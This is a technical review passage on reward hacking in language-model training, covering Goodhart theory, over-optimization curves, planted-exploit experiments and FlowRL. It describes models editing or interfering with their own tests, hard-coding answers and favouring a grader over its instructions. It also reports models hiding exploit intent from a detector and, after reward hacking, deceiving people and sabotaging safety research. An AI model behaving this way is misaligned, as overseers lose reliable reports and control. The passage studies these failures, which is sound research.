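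Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a policy's distance from its reference model is not enough to judge the danger. A small change can concentrate probability on an exploit the model could already produce, and a large change can favor outputs that the reward scores accurately. In the programming example, the policy at β = 0.05 has a reverse KL of 0.27 from the demonstrators and a worth of 0.754. A policy that always does A is farther away, at 0.51, but has a higher worth of 0.8. Wahi also points out that some reward errors are harmless. A reward that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selection cannot exploit the error.

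### When errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a stronger result against relying on distance from the reference model. If extreme errors in the reward are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and gaining no worth. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

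The condition concerns the tail of the distribution of scores, meaning the probability F̄(t) that an output of the reference model scores above t. The distribution is heavy-tailed if

exp(at) F̄(t) → ∞ as t grows, for every a > 0,

so that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. The proof starts from the reference model and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on either side of that threshold. These outputs alone then add at least c to the average score. For large t, the cost in KL divergence is at most about

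(c/t) log [c / (t F̄(t))].

With a heavy tail, this penalty shrinks to zero as t grows. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, F̄(t) = 1/t³, with a light one, F̄(t) = exp(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference model in all but one output in 100,000, and that output raises the average score by 10. With the light tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference model at every threshold.

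Kwa and colleagues conclude that such a policy gains no worth, assuming that worth is light-tailed. They prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. If errors make the score heavy-tailed but worth is light-tailed, the score can therefore grow without limit while worth stays near or below its original level. They extend the argument to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text. This part of their work does not require error and worth to be independent.

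The formula for the penalized optimum also fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because the sum Z, which makes the tilted probabilities add up to 1, is infinite for every β. The objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty is.

The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which leaves open whether worth also increases. They are more pessimistic about methods that hold the divergence fixed, because a policy could then raise its score most easily by making rare exploits more extreme.

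Current rewards may not meet the condition. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference Llama model, but would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed much higher scores.

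A bounded reward, such as one between 0 and 1, prevents this particular failure. A policy can still exploit a bounded reward, as in the programming example, where every score lies between 0 and 1.

### What happens when error depends on worth

For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that worth grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that error and worth are independent and worth has no upper limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent of worth, and they give an example in which a seemingly mild dependence removes the guarantee. In the example, worth follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact when worth is above 1 or below −1, and has normal errors with a variance of 4 in between. The errors average zero at every level of worth, but the most extreme scores come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range with large errors. The average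 worth of the selected outputs therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the guarantee fails with either value.

They suggest that this dependence explains the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors would not cause a decline. Bad outputs may activate features that wrongly raise a reward model's score.

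El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had separately distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They found that the tail of the error determines which applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence. When worth and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, they find that for a high threshold m,

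E[worth | score > m] ≈ m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when tails are light, because worth still rises with the score. This relies on their condition that worth varies more than error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that condition, worth can fall as the score rises. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, worth falls by about a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold, even with light tails.

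In the heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly when worth is low. Average worth then falls to its minimum as the threshold m rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. It shrinks like 1/m² in one setting and like 1/m³ in another with a lighter tail. How error relates to worth can therefore matter more than how heavy the tail is.

This weakens predictions from the heavy-tail theorem. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, one participant argued that when error depends on worth, the result depends mostly on the worth of outcomes with extremely high error, and doubted that those outcomes would be good. Another replied that worth is probably about as heavy-tailed as error, and that nobody can predict much unless the two are independent. The post gives no guarantee either way when worth is heavy-tailed.

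Another response is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ π(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^(α−1).

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, so a huge ratio on a rare output adds little to it. The Rényi divergence averages a power of that ratio. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 at t = 1,000 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in score for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws such as 1/t³.

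They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, making the reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to powers as high as 10 while preserving their order and sign. Ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but were much more stable with Rényi penalties. However, the runs used the same penalty weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so some of the stability may have come from a stronger penalty.

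### Exploiting without narrowing, and narrowing without exploiting

Selecting for high scores often makes a policy narrower, but a flawed reward can do harm even when the policy stays varied. The policies in the heavy-tail proof are almost as varied as the reference model. In the programming example, entropy falls while worth is improving, then rises as the exploit spreads. At β = 0.03, entropy is 1.03, higher than the demonstrators' 0.90, although nearly half of the programs are useless. A trainer who treated low entropy as a warning sign would therefore be reassured while the exploit was spreading.

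A policy can also spread its probability over many versions of one exploit. If a thousand different programs fool the grader in the same way, a policy that uses them equally often has an entropy of 6.9 and a worth of zero, while a policy that always does A has an entropy of zero and a worth of 0.8. Losing B while keeping A is mode collapse, but it changes neither the score nor the worth.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish collapse from an error in the reward. They say collapse would occur even with a perfect reward, but that exploiting the reward can make collapse worse. In the last row of the exploit table, for example, a single exploit has displaced the other behaviors.

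### What narrowness adds to a flawed reward

Narrowness makes failures correlated. Suppose two models each give a wrong answer 10% of the time. The first fails at random on every task, while the second always fails on the same 10% of tasks. If a user takes a majority vote over eleven answers to each task, the first model's error rate falls to about 0.03%, provided that its correct answers agree. The second model's error rate stays at 10%, because its eleven answers are either all right or all wrong. A user who treats agreement among samples as a sign of confidence would also fully trust the second model's wrong answers.

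A narrow policy also produces fewer good samples to compare with the bad ones. At β = 0.05, ten programs from the policy almost always include a sound one. At β = 0.02, all ten are exploits 67% of the time. But variety helps only if someone chooses among the samples by a better standard than the original reward. If the same flawed grader picks the best of ten programs at β = 0.05, it picks X 44% of the time, though fewer than 6% of the policy's attempts are X.

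A policy that has lost its alternatives is also harder to repair. Suppose the trainers fix the grader so that X scores 0, but only one in a thousand of the policy's programs is a sound solution. With groups of sixteen samples, about 98% of groups contain no sound solution. If all sixteen samples are exploits, they all earn 0, and a method such as GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. If the policy had kept A and B at a combined 10%, 81% of groups would include at least one of them.

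A repeated exploit is easier to notice, however. A reviewer who can recognize X would almost certainly find it within a few programs at β = 0.02. If X made up 0.1% of the outputs, the reviewer would have only a 9.5% chance of seeing it in a sample of 100. For the policy in the last row of the heavy-tail table, a sample of 1,000 outputs would include an extreme one only about 1% of the time. A single repeated exploit may also need only one correction to the grader, while many unrelated exploits would need many corrections.

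Wahi describes a similar tradeoff for prompts, which can hold an exploit without changing the model's weights. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, but people can read it, compare versions and remove it. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The developers could read the new wording, but they could see its effect only because they also had a measure other than the judge's score. Reviewers of a narrow policy face the same limit. If they share the reward's blind spot, as human raters may when a reward model was trained on their judgments, they can see the same exploit in every sample and still approve it.

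## What happens when models are trained on flawed rewards?

In several training runs, an exploit grew from fewer than 1% of a model's outputs to at least half within about 100 steps. Other models trained on the same kind of flawed reward never developed the exploit. Most of these experiments measured how common an exploit became or how much it reduced quality, but did not track how varied the outputs were, so it is still unclear whether variety falls before or after a policy finds an exploit.

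### Wedding parties and a summary template

One early case is known only from an anecdote. The online post *Mysteries of mode collapse* relays Paul Christiano's account of a team at OpenAI, where he worked at the time, that accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model's stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening it received. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

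The reward was flawed because a cheerful text is not necessarily a good continuation of a story. The sentiment scorer probably gave weddings higher scores than other happy events, which would make a wedding the best-scoring ending for almost any plot. If so, the model exploited the reward and collapsed onto one theme at the same time. However, the evidence is thin because the account is second-hand, it doesn't give the share of stories that ended with a wedding, and the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

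The same post discusses samples that OpenAI published from a summarizer trained too far against a model of human preferences. The summarizer's outputs for people's requests for advice all followed one template, down to misspellings such as "postponees". Human raters are unlikely to have wanted the misspellings, so an error in the reward model probably caused them. Unlike the post's better-known examples from text-davinci-002, both of these cases came from reward training.

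### The over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the harm from training on flawed rewards. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold reward, which the optimization did not use directly.

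The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of KL(π || π_init), where π_init is the policy before optimization, these formulas fit the results:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero shows where each curve peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
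|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-n selection therefore loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses it at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. This makes reinforcement learning look more robust than it is, because it moves much farther from the initial policy for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

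The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has a known defect near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models made β smaller, so the decline was gentler. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes and doubted that either model was capable enough to manipulate its reward deliberately.

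"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" ran most of its experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one gave the policy a higher proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but no measurably higher gold reward. The penalty worked like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh human feedback helps. If trainers replace the reward model k times at equal intervals on the way to distance d, the final gold reward rises by β d log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same each time and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

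The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO that train directly on preferences. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the tradeoff but did not remove the decline.

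A gold model is a substitute for human judgment, and these curves don't show its errors, whether they are its own or shared with people's real preferences. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reduce the dependence on a single judge by scoring the trained policy with three models from different families. The curves also don't measure variety in the policy's outputs.

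### How quickly a rare exploit spreads

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company planted an exploit so that it could count exploits exactly. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run in the table rewarded a different word.

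| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays an exploit and that no starting share is low enough to be safe. The softmax gradient predicts such a delay for a rare behavior. But the three lowest starting shares exactly match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so they may be quite inaccurate. In practice, a behavior can also be too rare to be sampled during a run. At a batch size of 128, a run of 100 steps draws 12,800 samples, so a behavior with a probability of one in a million per sample would appear in only about 1.3% of such runs, unless other changes in the policy made it more common first.

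The difficulty of the legitimate task also affected how quickly a flawed reward changed the model's outputs. In another set of runs, the model had to follow visible writing rules while a hidden reward favored the word "silver". Half the outputs contained the word after 77 steps when the rules were moderately hard and the model was still improving at them. This took 47 steps when the rules were so easy that the model always succeeded, and 38 when they were so hard that it almost always failed.

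This probably happens because, when every sample scores the same on the visible task, only the hidden word gives some samples a higher reward than others. A rule against the letter *v* should have discouraged "silver", but it made the word spread faster because it also made the visible score harder to raise.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reward flaws that were less artificial, in 325 runs that trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In one environment, a program could interfere with its own tests. In the other, it could earn full reward by handling only the examples shown in the prompt. The paper defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs used the flaw.

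Policies that exploited more before training did not reliably reach 50% sooner, and some took longer. Even with the same starting policy, the onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem, and it differed between repeated runs of the same recipe. Prime Intellect's pattern therefore seems to hold when only the exploit changes, but it can't be used to rank different models and recipes by risk.

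Drawing more samples per problem tended to make exploitation start earlier, since a larger group is more likely to include a rare exploit. Starting with easy problems also led to early exploitation. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct programs compete with the exploit. They built a simulator of these dynamics and used it to choose four better orderings. In real runs, these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, nearly doubling the safe training time, but did not prevent exploitation.

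In the first environment, the count also included working programs that had interfered with the tests, so an onset of 50% does not mean that half the programs were useless. In the second, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding took over. One plausible explanation is that hard-coding is the same trick on every problem, so when it succeeds on one problem, the model becomes more likely to use it on others.

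Rewards can be flawed even when nobody has written a faulty test. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model's probabilities supply the score. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher gave high scores to a student's rare degenerate answers, and training amplified them until the student collapsed. Runs that excluded these answers from training recovered, which is good evidence that the answers caused the collapse.

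### The same exploit in a predictor and a reward-trained policy

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing imitation and reward training. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine numbers to reach a target. It writes its solution in one file, and a second file checks it. Because the model can edit both files, it can pass the check without solving the puzzle. The training reward depends on the check, but the researchers separately test each answer against the original puzzle.

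Eight instruction-following models were first trained on the reward alone. Two learned to exploit its flaw, while the other six got better at the puzzles even though their reward had the same flaw.

Next, they fine-tuned the models that had resisted on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it could not find an answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the reward:

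| Training | Exploits afterward |
|---|---|
| Reward only | little or none |
| Demonstrations with 1.2% exploits | close to 0% |
| Demonstrations with 1.2% exploits, then reward | 85% |
| Demonstrations without exploits, then reward | close to 0% |

The 85% comes from sampling at a temperature of 1, and the figure was 96% when the model always chose its most probable token. As a predictor, the model exploited the check about as rarely as its demonstrators did. Training on the reward then increased the exploits from almost none to most of the outputs. Removing the exploits from the demonstrations prevented this, and the model then solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other condition tested. For this model and length of training, neither the flawed reward nor the few bad demonstrations did much harm alone.

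The combination is not always harmful. Llama 3.1 8B received the same demonstrations and reward but hardly ever exploited the check, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The researchers do not know why, but suggest differences in pretraining as a possible reason. In another test, they used 2,000 demonstrations each time and varied only the share containing exploits. After reward training, Qwen2.5-3B produced exploits about 19% of the time when that share was 5%, and around half the time when it was 10% or 20%.

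The effect also appeared outside the puzzles. On HumanEval programming problems, another model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be exploits rose from 3% originally to 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after imitation and rose to 17% after reward training. These solutions hard-coded answers instead of editing the check, so the models had not simply memorized one trick. These numbers are less exact than those for the puzzles because the judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

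Prediction doesn't protect against exploits when they are common in the data, since an ideal predictor reproduces them as often as they occur there. Khalifa and colleagues contrast the small amount of contamination in their data with *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which deliberately built a dataset mostly out of demonstrated exploits.

OpenAI researchers tested the wider effects of such imitation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of exploits and compared it with a version trained on ordinary solutions. Neither version gave any misaligned answers on their main test, but the one trained on exploits showed more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona. They treat this as a possible early warning, though it is weaker evidence than a change in behavior.

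A predictor can also find a shortcut that nobody demonstrated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a model trained by supervised learning to recognize pneumonia in chest scans. The model learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### Exploits in production models

An exploit can also spread back and forth between imitation and reward training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it scored outputs with creature words higher than other outputs for the same problem.

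The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI applied the reward only when the personality was on, but during training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the outputs containing these mentions then entered the supervised training data for later models. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

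This flaw is mild, since mentioning a goblin does not make an answer wrong, but it shows how a predictor can inherit an exploit from an earlier reward-trained model. To fix it, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, the same kind of repair that worked in the puzzle experiment.

There is less data on how exploits spread in more serious cases. Rogero describes tests in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 instructions that conflicted with what a grader would reward. The model increasingly favored what the grader would reward as training went on. He also reports Anthropic's finding in November 2025 that a model which learned to exploit its coding rewards became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

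Measured shares can also understate exploitation. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave a reasoning model access to its own tests. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the model first exploited the tests openly, then hid its intent under stronger optimization while continuing to exploit them. If a detector relies on visible intent, a falling count could mean fewer exploits or better-hidden ones.

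### Does narrowing come first?

Research on image generators tends to treat reduced diversity as a result of reward exploitation. *GARDO* (2025) calls it a significant consequence of exploiting the reward, made worse by reinforcement learning's tendency to favor a few modes. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports that shortcuts often appear as mode collapse or repeated structures. A dominant exploit would reduce the variety of images, but the final outputs would look the same if the model had narrowed before finding the exploit.

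*What Broke & Why* lists entropy collapse and reward exploitation as separate failures of language-model training. It reports that in entropy collapse, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, often between steps 20 and 50, and the samples become identical. When a model exploits its reward, the reward score holds steady or rises while an independent measure of quality falls.

Prime Intellect's runs come closest to a timeline. The variance of the hidden reward within a group of samples was near zero at first, peaked when between 34% and 58% of outputs used the word, and fell back toward zero as the word spread further. Any reward of 1 or 0 follows this pattern as more outputs earn it, because its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share that do, and this is highest at one half and zero at both ends. The rise and fall therefore isn't evidence that exploitation was followed by collapse.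 The variance measures only whether outputs differ in using the word, and the stories could have become more or less alike in every other way.

Some other features of the stories changed along with the exploit. In the run that rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model seems to have switched to a kind of story where a weekday made sense. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, because copper keys and copper-colored leaves already fit the forest setting.

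Khalifa and colleagues suggest that imitation followed by reward training caused mode collapse around the exploit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They point to its drop from 96% to 85% when sampled at a temperature of 1, while a smaller model trained on the reward alone barely changed, from 61% to 60%. This comparison is hard to read as evidence of collapse, because a fully collapsed policy would give nearly the same answer at either temperature. By this test, the smaller model is the narrower one. The kinds of exploit each model used are better evidence. Almost all of the larger model's exploits edited the check, and all of the smaller model's changed the target number. Each model had settled on one kind of exploit, but these counts come from the end of training, so they can't show when that happened.

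The answer may also depend on when exploitation begins. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) argue in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that, before any exploit becomes visible, a model trained on a flawed reward learns to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the reward will accept it. If so, a policy could narrow after it learns to distinguish correctness from reward acceptance but before anyone detects an exploit.

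Even if narrowing did come first, rewarding variety would be a risky remedy. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model can exploit the diversity reward, since varied answers to a hard problem are much easier to produce than correct ones. The method therefore caps this reward and gives it only to correct answers.

None of these experiments settles the order, because none measured both the variety of outputs and the share of exploits at every step of the same run. The records from Deng and colleagues' 325 runs might allow these measurements, because they include the sampled programs from each step. The researchers plan to release them.

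## Does matching a distribution built from the reward prevent exploitation?

Matching a distribution built from the reward does not by itself prevent exploitation. An exploit has a high score, so a policy that samples behaviors in proportion to their scores will use it often. Such a policy is safer only if its target distribution also depends on something besides the score, such as how often demonstrators choose each behavior, and limits how far a high score can raise a behavior's probability above that baseline.

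### Generative flow networks

The best-known method of this kind is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for problems such as molecule design, where chemists want to test a varied batch of promising candidates instead of one best guess. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, for example by adding one group of atoms at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to its reward R(x), which must be positive.

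The same molecule can result from many different orders of steps, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, give a condition that avoids computing this sum. For every path τ that ends in x,

Z P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x).

P_F(τ) is the probability that the policy follows the path, and Z is a single learned number. P_B(τ | x) is a second distribution, which divides R(x) among the paths that lead to x. Its probabilities add up to 1 over those paths, so summing both sides over them gives Z P(x) = R(x), which makes P(x) proportional to R(x).

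In Sinha and colleagues' grid world, 35 paths lead to one outcome and 7 lead to another with the same reward. If P_B divides each outcome's reward evenly among its paths, each path to the first outcome gets 1/35 of the reward and each path to the second gets 1/7, so the policy reaches each outcome half the time. A policy that made all 42 paths equally likely would reach the first outcome 83% of the time.

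In training, the program samples a path and lowers the squared error

[log (Z P_F(τ) / (R(x) P_B(τ | x)))]².

Whitammer and colleagues prove that if this error is zero on every path, the policy samples exactly in proportion to the reward.

A language model writes from left to right, so there is only one path to each text. P_B is then always 1, and the condition becomes Z π(y) = R(y). Whitammer and colleagues point out that in this case, training a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a suitable entropy bonus. When the samples come from the current policy, the average update is the one that ordinary policy gradients would make with the reward

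log R(y) − log π(y).

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) states the equivalent result that this update lowers the reverse KL from the policy to the target. So for language models, a GFlowNet differs from penalized reward training mainly in its target.

### Six targets for the same four behaviors

The programming example shows how much the choice of target matters. Each row gives the policy that would match its target perfectly.

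| Target | A | B | C | X | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration shares | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.77 |
| Score alone | 26% | 26% | 16% | 32% | 0.49 |
| exp(15 × score) alone | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.05% | 91% | 0.07 |
| Shares × score | 62% | 31% | 6.4% | 0.13% | 0.78 |
| Shares × exp(15 × score) | 65% | 33% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.78 |
| Best-scoring tenth of the demonstrations | 66% | 33% | 0% | 1% | 0.79 |

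A policy that samples in proportion to score alone is more varied than the demonstrators, but it uses the exploit X about a third of the time. Inverse probability scaling leads to the same distribution. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which makes all answers above a threshold equally likely, would also produce X about a third of the time if the threshold were 0.8.

Matching a distribution built from the score alone can spread the exploit sooner than maximizing the score. Plain reward training that starts from the demonstrators' shares makes X rarer at first, while the trajectory-balance update makes it more common from the first step. X starts with only 0.1% of the probability but the target gives it 32%, so its error is by far the largest.

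A target built without demonstrations does even worse on real tasks, because it counts every possible text separately. If a thousand programs fooled the grader and A, B and C each had only one version, sampling in proportion to score would produce an exploit 99.8% of the time. Multiplying by the demonstration shares removes this problem, because each exploit is then also weighted by how often the demonstrators used it.

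Multiplying by the shares protects against exploitation only while the score's influence stays small. The distribution proportional to shares × exp(15 × score) is the exact optimum of reward training with the usual KL penalty at β = 1/15. At β = 1/50, the factor multiplying the score rises from 15 to 50, and X gets 96% of the probability.

### FlowRL on mathematics and programming

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies trajectory balance to reasoning language models. The researchers describe their method as matching the reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. Their target is the reference model's probability times exp(15 r), where r is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A small extra network estimates log Z for each question.

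They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming. The comparison methods included GRPO and PPO. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well an answer will score. The mathematics columns give average accuracy over six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 |
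|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 56.3% |

FlowRL had the best average scores throughout, but it did not score highest on every benchmark. On the 2023 AMC, a mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. Some of the comparison runs also look weak. GRPO lowered the larger model's accuracy on one benchmark from 27.0% to 19.0%. After GRPO, the larger model scored 61.6% on MATH500, while *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports 71% to 77% for 7-billion-parameter models, with different training and sampling.

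To measure variety, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how much the answers to AIME problems differed in approach. FlowRL's rating was nearly double PPO's, which was the highest among the other methods. But the ratings covered wrong answers as well as right ones, and even the larger FlowRL model got more than three quarters of its AIME answers wrong, so much of the measured variety may be among failed attempts. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL's lead over PPO was 2.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 points with sixteen. If FlowRL had mainly added new ways to succeed, its lead should have grown with more attempts.

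### How much of FlowRL is matching?

Zhu and colleagues show that optimizing their FlowRL objective is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the reward, the policy's entropy and the reference model's log probability. The last two terms add up to −KL(π || π_ref), so this is the usual KL-penalized objective, whose target distribution GX-Chen and colleagues blame for mode collapse. However, FlowRL applies the penalty in a different place from the GRPO objective in Zhu and colleagues' paper. It in effect subtracts the log ratio of π to π_ref from the reward, as Shah and colleagues did in the runs that produced their best models, so part of FlowRL's advantage may come from implementing the penalty correctly.

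FlowRL also divides the log probabilities by the number of tokens in the answer, to keep long answers from destabilizing training. This changes the target. If every answer has L tokens, the error is zero when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(15 L r(y)).

For 1,000-token answers, this is the optimum of the usual objective at β = 1/15,000. In the programming example, with the raw scores, X would get practically all the probability even if the programs were only ten tokens long. The exact solution of the objective is therefore far narrower than the stated target suggests, although FlowRL's training runs are too short to reach it. For a right-or-wrong reward, the exact solution is close to the filtered model, which Kruszewski and colleagues use as the target for α-DPG.

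The closest work to a replication is *GFlowRL*, in which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned estimate of log Z with random noise. Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. They conclude that the network that estimates log Z contributes almost nothing, and that FlowRL's gains can't come from the normalization in trajectory balance. This is because a number that doesn't depend on the sampled answer has no effect on the average policy gradient update, so log Z acts only as a baseline, and a bad baseline adds noise.

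The noise was severe in the original FlowRL training log, where 55 of 421 steps had gradients above a million, while GRPO's gradients stayed below 7. Liu and colleagues also report that FlowRL failed to converge on two larger Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Their method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z from the group of sampled answers and limits extreme errors. It trained stably on both models and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 40.9%, compared with 37.0% without the limit on extreme errors.

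On a scale from 1 to 5, an AI judge rated the variety of answers at 1.21 for GRPO, 1.15 for PPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. These ratings agree with the original finding, but the two papers share two authors, and the FlowRL accuracy scores are identical to the published ones, so the researchers apparently did not retrain FlowRL for the comparison. The ratings also don't show that FlowRL matched its target. When the researchers gave it an artificial target with three separate peaks, it produced nearly uniform samples after 500 steps and missed the peaks, so a policy's answers can be varied because it failed to match the target distribution.

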